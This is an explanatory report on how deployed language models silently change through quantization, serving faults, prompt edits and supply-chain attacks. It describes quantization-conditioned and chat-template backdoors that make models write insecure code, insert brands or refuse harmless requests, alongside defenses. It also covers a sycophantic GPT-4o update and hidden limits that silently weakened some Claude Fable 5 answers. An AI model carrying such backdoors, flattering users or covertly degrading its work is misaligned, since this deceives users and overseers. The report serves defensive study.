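| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Kadadekar measured refusals in more than one way, which is why the AI judge's largest figure, 57 points, is lower than 68. Either number would be alarming in a released model. The baselines also vary, because Kadadekar used the most precise version available when there was no 16-bit version.

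AWQ and GPTQ are not always dangerous. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 23 points below its baseline, but Kaya's AWQ version of the same model didn't show the shift that simple 4-bit rounding caused. The two studies used different prompts and builds. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), both methods left Google's Gemma-7B within one point of its original 92.9% rate of safe answers. Q4_K_M looks better so far, since Kaya also found no shift with it in either of the two models that other 4-bit formats had affected. But this evidence covers only a few small models.

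In the same tests, quantizing Gemma with a method called SmoothQuant reduced the share of unsafe answers from 6.9% to zero. The share of safe answers also fell to zero, because 99.8% of the output was invalid. The model would have scored perfectly on a safety test that counted only harmful answers.

### Public files that don't work

In a September 2026 study, Patodiya measured how often public quantized files fail outright in the official library of Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally. The study covered all 305 files in 15 model lines that could write code, followed instructions and took up at most 8 gigabytes. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy programming problems. If a file solved at most two and more precise versions of the same model did well, Patodiya then tested it on all 164 problems in HumanEval+, a standard test.

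Seven files, or 2.3%, did not work. Six solved none of the 164 problems and the other solved six. All seven were among the 48 files that stored a model of at most 4 billion parameters at roughly 2-bit or 3-bit precision, so the failure rate in that group was about 15%. The broken files don't crash, and they produce text at normal speed. When Patodiya asked one for a function that returns the length of a string, it wrote a fluent introduction, a function header and a description of the function, but no code to compute the length.

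Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven broken files from the developers' original weights and got exactly the same numbers, which rules out corruption and tampering. These five broke because the recipe rounded the weights without calibration, which uses sample text to find the weights that matter most. Calibration raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from zero to between 76 and 113 solved problems at three of its four broken levels, but helped much less at the fourth. The same uncalibrated recipe worked on the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the recipe alone. The other two broken files are versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and their cause is unknown.

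An earlier version of the study wrongly blamed defective conversion. Patodiya had compared the broken files with another distributor's calibrated files, so the difference in recipe looked like damage from conversion.

Patodiya proposes that registries test every low-bit file before publishing it:

- Where a 16-bit version exists, compare how well the two versions predict ordinary text. The five rebuilt files did at least 27 times worse than their originals on the usual measure, perplexity, while the 4-bit versions of the same models were within about 5%.
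- Run the 15 problems, which takes about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card, and publish files that solve at least nine and pass the perplexity check.
- Give doubtful files the full test, and publish them only if they solve at least 17 of the 164 problems.
- If a file fails almost completely, build a calibrated version and test that. If it fails too, don't offer the model at that level.

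These checks take little effort and would have caught all seven files, but they are only meant to catch near-total failure. The 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed the screen with a score of 13 out of 15, but it solved only 10 of 49 other problems, while a 4-bit version solved 28. The screen also covers only Python programming and does not test refusals. As of October 2026, two months after the first tests, Ollama's library was still serving the five rebuilt files unchanged, with no warning on their pages.

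### Backdoors that quantization activates

The problems so far were accidents, but attackers can also exploit quantization. In a quantization-conditioned backdoor, an attacker prepares a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once somebody quantizes it. Even thorough testing of the full-precision model doesn't reveal the bad behavior, because it isn't there yet.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) showed that image classifiers can be altered so that they lose accuracy when quantized. One altered model recognized 93.2% of images in a ten-category test at 32 bits but 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing. An unaltered model kept its accuracy of 93.6% at 8 bits. In a subtler version of the attack, accuracy on one chosen category fell from 98.9% to zero, while accuracy on the rest stayed at about 92%. Hong and colleagues assumed an attacker who supplies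 the model and knows the victim's data and training setup. Of the countermeasures they tried, only retraining the model worked consistently.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) extended the threat to language models and argued that it was far more worrying there because so many people share and download them. The attack worked only on simple formats, which round each weight by a fixed rule. Many people hoped that more complex formats were safe, or at least had no evidence that they weren't.

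Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that GGUF quantization is vulnerable to attack. They attacked three models to make them write insecure code, refuse harmless requests, or insert a brand name into answers. The table gives their results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Behavior | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model after Q4_K_M quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
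| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model looks better than the original on code security, so a careful buyer might prefer it. Its scores on general knowledge tests hardly change after quantization, so those tests wouldn't reveal the attack either. A single altered model could misbehave when converted to any of nine GGUF formats. In another experiment, an attacked Qwen2.5-3B complied with 8.0% of harmful requests at full precision and 93.7% after quantization.

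Egashira and colleagues assume that the attacker can train and publish the full-precision model and knows which formats are popular, but can't change the quantization software. An honest volunteer then quantizes the model and shares the result, so the volunteer's identity and good intentions don't protect users. The attacker still has to persuade people to use the model. All of these results come from models that researchers altered themselves.

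A simple defense is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing. Egashira and colleagues found that this can work, but the right amount of noise differs by model. The amount that worked for Qwen2.5-3B was ten times what Llama 3.1 8B needed, and at that level the noise began to damage Llama's abilities.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, June 2026) proposed a more targeted defense called QVec. It calculates how quantization would move each weight, shifts the original weights slightly the other way, and then quantizes them. On an attacked Gemma-2B at 8 bits, QVec cut the share of answers containing the attacker's keyword from 92.9% to 0.07%, the same as at full precision. It worked less well against needless refusals, which fell from 60.7% to 10.3% in one 4-bit format, compared with 2.4% at full precision.

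QVec's main drawback is that it makes the model less capable. In another 4-bit format, Gemma-2B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.9 to 31.9. The defender also has to choose how large a shift to make. Yang and colleagues' procedure picks the best size using examples of the attack if any are available, but a real defender often won't have any. QVec also doesn't cover attacks in which the quantization tool is malicious.

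In November, *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) presented a defense that needs no examples of the attack. It runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model, measures how each part's output differs from the full-precision version, and adds a correction for the main differences. Seo and colleagues tested it on four language models against three known attacks. The full version brought average attack success below 4% in most settings, although under one attack Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused 11.3% of harmless requests. The defense raised MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.2 points compared with the undefended quantized models, whereas QVec lowered them by 4.9 to 11.4 points.

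The difference was greatest on a newer type of attack, which succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defense.

| Defense against the newer attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 58.7% |
| QVec | 65.6% |
| ReQOR, small version | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full version | 0.3% |

The full version of ReQOR increases the average model's memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes, losing much of what quantization saved. The small version increases it to only 2.90. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against attackers who know about it and design around it. This matters because the newer attack had already defeated defenses that worked well against older attacks.

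QVec and ReQOR both need the full-precision weights, so they are tools for whoever quantizes the model. A person who downloads a finished GGUF file depends on the volunteer who made it to apply them. The main language-model results for both defenses are for other 8-bit and 4-bit formats, not the GGUF formats that Egashira and colleagues attacked.

Quantization may also hide ordinary backdoors, which are already active at full precision and respond to a trigger in the input. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) ran five detection methods on each of two image classifiers with such backdoors. In 10 tests at each precision, the methods detected the backdoor 2 times at full precision, 0 times at 8 bits and 1 time at 4 bits. The backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time at 8 bits.

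This was a very small test, with one kind of attack and one model design. Four of the five methods found nothing even at full precision, so the whole decline comes from the fifth, Neural Cleanse, failing on two models. Neural Cleanse looks for an output category that is unusually easy to trigger, and at 8 bits every category looked equally easy. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning models before quantization. That is reasonable for ordinary backdoors but would miss quantization-conditioned ones, so a careful operator needs to test the model both before and after quantization.

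### Chat templates

A GGUF file can also contain the model's chat template, and leaving it out can make the model perform much worse. Patodiya tested two volunteer-made files of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that had no template, so the software used a generic one. The files solved 16 and 18 of the 164 programming problems, compared with 98 and 101 when used with the template the model was trained on.

A template is a small program, so it can also carry an attack. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that an altered template can give the model hidden instructions when the user's message contains a particular phrase. They tested 18 models from seven families on four inference engines. With the phrase present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and in other tests the models inserted links chosen by the attacker more than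 80% of the time. Fogel and colleagues measured no decline in accuracy when the phrase was absent.

The attacker needs no access to the training process or the victim's computers, and only has to publish a file that somebody downloads. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Filters that inspect users' messages don't help, because the hidden instructions come from the template.

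The weights in such a file are genuine, so a comparison of the weights alone, like the one Patodiya used to diagnose broken files, would find a perfect match. The hash of the whole file changes, but volunteers' conversions of the same model often have different hashes anyway, so an unfamiliar hash wouldn't look suspicious.

Templates are short and readable, unlike weights. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates. A registry could probably compare all of them with the developers' own templates and flag any that differ for review.

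### What a release check should compare

A release check should compare the exact file that users will get, including its template, with the checkpoint it came from. Both should run on the same engine with the same settings, because changing the engine alone can alter results as much as quantization does. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey in which the same weights were run on five engines. Scores on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points, and the jailbreak success rate varied by 8.9 points.

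The limit on answer length also affects test results. When Verma raised it from 8 to 1,024 tokens for one model, the model's mathematics score rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. In safety tests, a low limit can cut off a reply just as the model starts to comply. Kaya's limit of 128 tokens cut off 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies in the forced-start test. The AI judge's verdicts differed from the human labels about twice as often on replies that reached the limit.

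The tester should give the original and quantized versions the same prompts and count the changes in each direction. For Llama-3.2-3B on Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 answers went from complying to not complying and 13 went the other way, a net change of 41 answers, or 10.3 percentage points. If quantization had no overall effect, each of the 67 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The net change would then typically be about √67, or 8 answers, so a net change of 41 is very unlikely to be chance.

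Some answers will change even without any important change in the model. In Kaya's forced-start test, answers from the 8-bit versions got a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts, though the overall rates barely changed. Kaya therefore reports each 4-bit result next to the 8-bit one. *Exact on Paper* (2026) describes another approach, in which Blagojevich and Sunderland measure how much results drift after restarts and changes of engine or batch, and attribute only drift beyond that amount to quantization.

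Testers should report each task's result separately, because a gain in fluency can offset a loss of refusals in an average. At a minimum, they should report ordinary ability, compliance with harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones and the share of unusable answers. Comparing answers on ordinary prompts would reveal a model that has started recommending McDonald's in most of its replies. Testers also have to compare the template's text with the developer's original, because answers to test prompts won't reveal a template that changes the model's behavior only after a phrase they never type.

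## How have system prompts, routing and updates changed what users got?

Users of a hosted service have no model files to compare with the developer's originals, so most of what they know about changes to a model comes from the company's own accounts. These accounts usually appear after something has gone wrong. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all given them since early 2025. In most of these cases, the weights stayed the same and another part of the service changed.

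### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X. In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that the employee thought the change would help and didn't ask anyone for confirmation. xAI let users read the prompt, some of them noticed the line, and the company removed it. Babuschkin concluded that the system was working as it should. That's fair as far as detection goes, but nothing had stopped one employee from changing Grok's answers for everyone.

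By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The "unauthorized modification" directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts that users posted examples, a New York Times journalist documented the pattern the same day, and CNBC reproduced it. The behavior lasted several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

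xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, promised extra checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public can comment on each change. It didn't say who had made the modification or how that person had avoided the review.

The July failure was apparently an accident. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok, and the update restored old instructions that the company had meant to retire. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says it noticed the replies that morning, but it disabled the bot only after the update had been live for 16 hours, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours while engineers investigated.

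The engineers tested Grok's instructions to find the ones responsible for its hateful replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the lines they blamed. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to answer hateful posts with more hate. xAI removed the old code and reorganized the system, but hasn't said what review the update went through.

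### What a published prompt proves

By July, Grok's prompt was public on GitHub, where reporters read it. Over the July 4 weekend xAI had added a line telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and many people blamed that line for the offensive posts that followed. But xAI later blamed different lines from the ones that *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes from the published prompt. If xAI's account is right, the most harmful instructions reached Grok by a route that readers of the published prompt weren't watching. The published line may also have contributed, but outsiders can't test this because they can't run Grok with and without it.

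After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok didn't go back to naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation. It gave softer answers in April tests, even though xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI used other controls, such as further training or adjustments to the model's output probabilities. This is a guess, and a change in the posts and articles Grok draws on might also explain the difference. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

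Publishing Grok's system prompt on GitHub commits xAI to a text, records when that text changes, and gives thousands of readers a chance to spot a bad line that one reviewer missed. But it doesn't show that the servers load the same text, or that nothing else is added to it. If an employee edited the live prompt but not the GitHub copy, the only public trace would be Grok's answers. Publication therefore protects better against misguided changes that the company makes openly than against unauthorized ones like the May change that led xAI to start publishing.

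Asking the chatbot for its prompt is a poor substitute, because chatbots can make up the answer. The day after the May change, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that a temporary instruction to distrust mainstream narratives was responsible, but the text of that instruction comes from Grok itself.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

The three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 all began with routine engineering. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains why they were hard to find.

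The routing error began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming increase in the limit on input text. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributes requests across servers made the problem far worse, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had problems for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing.

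Customers who reached Claude through other companies were nearly unaffected. The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults didn't affect either service. An evaluation of Sonnet 4 run through Google in late August would have been accurate for Google's customers but would have overstated the quality that Anthropic's direct customers got.

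A misconfigured server setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in the middle of English answers.

The compiler fault affected the step in which the software finds the most likely candidates for the next token. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some of the calculations to 32 bits because the chip handles those faster. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left out of the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. The same prompt could work in one request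 and fail in the next. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect the decline users were describing. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another is that a small share of misrouted requests barely changes a test score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and misrouting a question lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 70%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by less than two answers, while chance alone typically moves it by nine or ten. At 16%, the expected loss is 32 answers, which a tester would probably notice, but only if the test went through the same routing as customers' requests at the right time. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

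Two other things slowed the investigation. Privacy rules, though good policy, limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems, so when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic also diagnosed the problems in stages. On September 9, it announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two bugs, which detailed user reports had helped to isolate. Three days later, it added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models. The last fixes reached all servers on September 18.

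Some programmers thought the remedy relied too heavily on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. His criticism is reasonable, because a program can directly compare an approximate ranking with an exact one. But the compiler fault came and went depending on the operations run before and after it, so a test of that piece alone could easily have passed.

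### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the problems came from the product built around the model and the servers, which were both fine.

| What Anthropic changed | Why | Live in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Long waits made the program look frozen | March 4 to April 7 |
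| Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | March 26 to April 10 |
| Added length limits to the system prompt | The new Claude Opus 4.7 was wordy | April 16 to April 20 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting, trading slightly worse results in its tests for much shorter waits. Users were told about the change in the program, but many still felt that Claude had become less intelligent and told Anthropic they would rather wait.

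The second change contained a bug. The program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it kept clearing it on every later turn of the session. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week.

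The length limits were instructions for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, it ran broader tests, removing individual lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the limits.

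None of this affected the API. An outside tester who sent questions to Opus 4.6 through the API every day that spring would have correctly found no problem with the model, even though people using the same model in Claude Code were getting worse work.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Nolan (2026) covered the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on April 14, nine days before the postmortem. According to Fortune (2026), the company rejected the charge that it hadn't been open and pointed to its full account of the causes. The account is unusually thorough, but it appeared seven weeks after the first change.

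Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get. It will also run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had approved this version, and the release pipeline delivered it without a bypassed check or a misconfigured server.

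The update changed the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The new version went through much more review than any of Grok's prompt changes seem to have had. It generally did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy,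 so OpenAI had only the testers' vague concern to weigh against good test results. It launched the model and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI uses user ratings to judge A/B tests, and it notes that such ratings can favor agreeable answers. Training on the same kind of ratings had therefore pushed the model toward flattery, which then improved its test results.

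By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from user feedback and its own monitoring. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, and Ristea and Mavroudis cite the case as an example of an unstable identifier. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle. OpenAI had released five major updates under that name in about a year.

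OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over concerns about behavior even when quantitative results are good. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

### When another model answers

Anthropic originally considered models of Claude Fable 5's class too dangerous for general release because they are so good at finding flaws in software. It was able to offer Fable 5 to everyone by openly routing flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. This is a good reason for routing, but routing makes the model's scores hard to interpret.

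The switch to Opus 4.8 is automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Customers using the programming interface get a refusal unless they have chosen to retry such requests on that model. The testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports.

| Test | With Opus 4.8 answering flagged questions | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
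| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

Routing has little effect on the overall index, but it makes a very large difference to scientists. Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science.

Anthropic also made some of Fable 5's answers less effective without telling the user. It did this when classifiers detected work on developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The company disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, points out that the launch announcement listed the visible restrictions but left this one out.

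Anthropic didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It said that enforcing its terms of use by technical means would avoid helping the people most willing to break them. The LessWrong post also suggests a reason for secrecy, which is that visible warnings let attackers see which attempts failed and keep adjusting them until one works. But the post questions whether Anthropic believed this, since it used visible warnings for cybersecurity, where the danger is arguably greater.

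Hidden limits seriously harm honest users, who can't report a false alarm they don't know about. They also undermine evaluation, because a researcher testing how well Fable 5 could help build language models might have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model could do. The 0.03% figure offers little reassurance here, since all the affected requests would be about the subject of the test.

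Critics learned of the policy from the system card rather than from anything odd in Fable 5's answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologized within about a day and said it would make the restriction visible. Requests covered by the restriction now go openly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers, which may be a drawback of the added openness.

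### Review, detection and speed

Changes to prompts and settings often get less scrutiny than changes to weights, but more scrutiny doesn't guarantee a better result.

| Case | What changed | Review beforehand | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | None known | Not disclosed |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Ability, safety and user tests; expert testers | About 5 days |
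| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Code review, bypassed | Several hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions restored by a code update | Not disclosed | 16 hours |
| Claude, August 2025 | Routing, server settings, sampling code | Evaluations that missed the faults | Up to 30 days before the main fixes |
| Claude Code, spring 2026 | Default effort, session handling, system prompt | Code reviews, tests, staff use | 4 to 34 days |
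| Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits on some answers | Company policy | 1 to 2 days |

Some of the longest-lasting problems came from the most carefully reviewed changes, partly because users notice a chatbot praising Hitler more easily than one becoming slightly forgetful. The reviews also had gaps, since OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy and some of Anthropic's staff were using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. A second reviewer would probably have stopped Grok's February change, but would have been much less likely to catch these problems.

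People outside the companies gave the first public warning in most of these cases. The cases may exaggerate how much companies depend on outsiders, because a company that catches a fault before anyone complains has little reason to publish a postmortem. Still, in both of its accounts, Anthropic credited users with helping it find the problems.

Users can report a problem but can't tell which system caused it. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

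Companies have good reasons to change a live system quickly. OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt reduced the harm before the rollback began. If OpenAI had needed to repeat every release test first, millions of people would have kept talking to the more sycophantic version. A company may also need to tighten a classifier within hours when someone finds a way around it. The Claude Code changes were meant to save time and computing, so they weren't urgent in this way. For future changes that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic plans broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

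## How have attackers compromised software release pipelines?

Attackers have repeatedly tampered with ordinary software between the programmers who write it and the people who install it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack. One successful attack can reach thousands of computers, because users install the malicious version themselves from a supplier they trust. AI companies build and publish models with many of the same tools, so these attacks show how attackers could compromise a model's release pipeline.

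Programmers write source code, and a build machine turns it into a package that users can install. Many projects keep their source code in a public repository, a shared store that records every change, so that anyone can review it. But in most of the cases in the table, a careful reader of the source code would have found nothing wrong, because the attackers interfered at a later step in the pipeline.

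| Attack | What failed | What a reviewer of the source would have seen |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Build machine | Nothing wrong |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Source and release files, through a trusted maintainer | Odd test files, but not the script that activated them |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Build automation, then a publishing credential | Nothing wrong in the program, but a weakness in the automation's settings |
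| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Third-party build tool, then a publishing credential | Nothing wrong in the program, but a build tool with no fixed version |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Credentials and the approval step | Nothing wrong in the program, but a changed address in the release settings |

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Intruders entered SolarWinds' network in 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They put malware on the machine that built Orion. During a build, the malware replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor, then restored the original, so reviewing the code in SolarWinds' repository would not have revealed the backdoor.

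SolarWinds signed the finished updates with its genuine signature and began sending them to customers in March 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers installed an affected version, though the intruders then broke into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a theft of its own tools.

Building the same source code on a second, separate machine could have exposed the attack, because any difference between the resulting files would have been a reason to investigate. This check only works if the build process always gives the same output for the same input, which is not true of many projects, and if the intruders don't control both machines.

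The attacker who compromised XZ Utils, a free compression program that comes with most versions of Linux, was one of the people in charge of its releases. Using the name Jia Tan, the attacker began sending the program's volunteer maintainer useful changes in 2021 and gradually gained the right to publish new versions. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases with a backdoor that could give its owner control of servers that accept remote logins.

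Some of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, the bundles of files that Linux distributors download. Anyone who built the program from the repository got a harmless version. To find the script, a reviewer would have needed to compare the archive with the repository file by file. Few people did that because the two often differ for innocent reasons.

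Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29, before the backdoor had reached most stable versions of Linux. Finding it that early was partly luck. Stronger passwords or better protection of signing keys wouldn't have prevented the attack, because Jia Tan was entitled to publish releases. Requiring a second person's approval might have, but a project with one tired volunteer often has nobody suitable to give it.

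### Build machines in machine learning

Ultralytics publishes widely used software for recognizing objects in images. Its automated build system ran with too many privileges when handling changes proposed by outsiders. In December 2024, attackers exploited this flaw to add a hidden cryptocurrency miner to the package, which the project's genuine pipeline then published. The security researcher Adnan Khan had already reported this kind of weakness to the project.

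The maintainers removed the bad version and published a replacement the next day, but it contained the same malware because they hadn't yet found the cause. Two days later the attackers published two more malicious versions, this time using a stolen publishing token that still worked. A token is a string of characters that a program uses like a password. These later versions didn't go through the build system, so repairing it would not have stopped them.

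Khan and another researcher, John Stawinski, had found a more consequential weakness in PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building and training AI models. PyTorch ran some of its automated jobs on self-hosted CI runners, meaning its own machines instead of the temporary ones that GitHub supplies. Anyone who had contributed to the project before, however trivially, could run code on these machines without a maintainer's approval. PyTorch also reused the machines from one job to the next, so an intruder could have reached credentials belonging to later jobs, including some that gave access to PyTorch's official releases.

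Khan and Stawinski reported the problem to PyTorch's creator, Meta, in August 2023 and described it publicly in January 2024. No malicious release resulted. The main remedy is to run every job on a fresh machine and to keep release credentials off any machine that runs outsiders' code. That is simple for a small project but can be costly for one like PyTorch, whose tests need many machines with expensive graphics processors.

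### Attacks on AI packages in spring 2026

Companies can run LiteLLM, the library for calling language models, as a gateway server that all their requests to those models pass through. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean account of the later attack, explains that such a gateway is an attractive target because a single break-in can expose all the keys it stores for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers.

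On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software. At the time, people were downloading LiteLLM over 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. The malicious versions stole credentials and were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company still advised anyone who had installed LiteLLM in the roughly five hours after the first upload to check their version.

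One victim of the LiteLLM attack noticed it because his computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that this was an unintended side effect of the malware. The victim published his findings, and the news reached several programmers' forums within an hour. Without the attackers' mistake, the malicious versions of LiteLLM might have stayed available much longer.

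The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded these packages directly to PyPI, and the public source code stayed clean. Users of the official Docker image, a bundle containing a program and everything it needs to run, were safe because LiteLLM builds the image from fixed versions of its components.

The company later compared its previous 20 PyPI releases with the matching source code and found no discrepancies. The same check would have exposed the March versions immediately, but package managers, the programs that install software, don't normally run it.

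LiteLLM believes the attackers got its publishing credentials through Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that a group called TeamPCP took over one of Trivy's automated accounts on March 19. The group published a malicious version and redirected 75 of the 76 version tags for Trivy's GitHub add-on, so even projects that requested a particular version by its tag could get the malicious one.

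Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build system. All its steps shared one environment, so the Trivy scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets were permanent passwords and tokens that still worked after the job ended. The build also didn't specify which version of Trivy to use. A reviewer who read the build settings as carefully as the program's code could have spotted at least the missing version.

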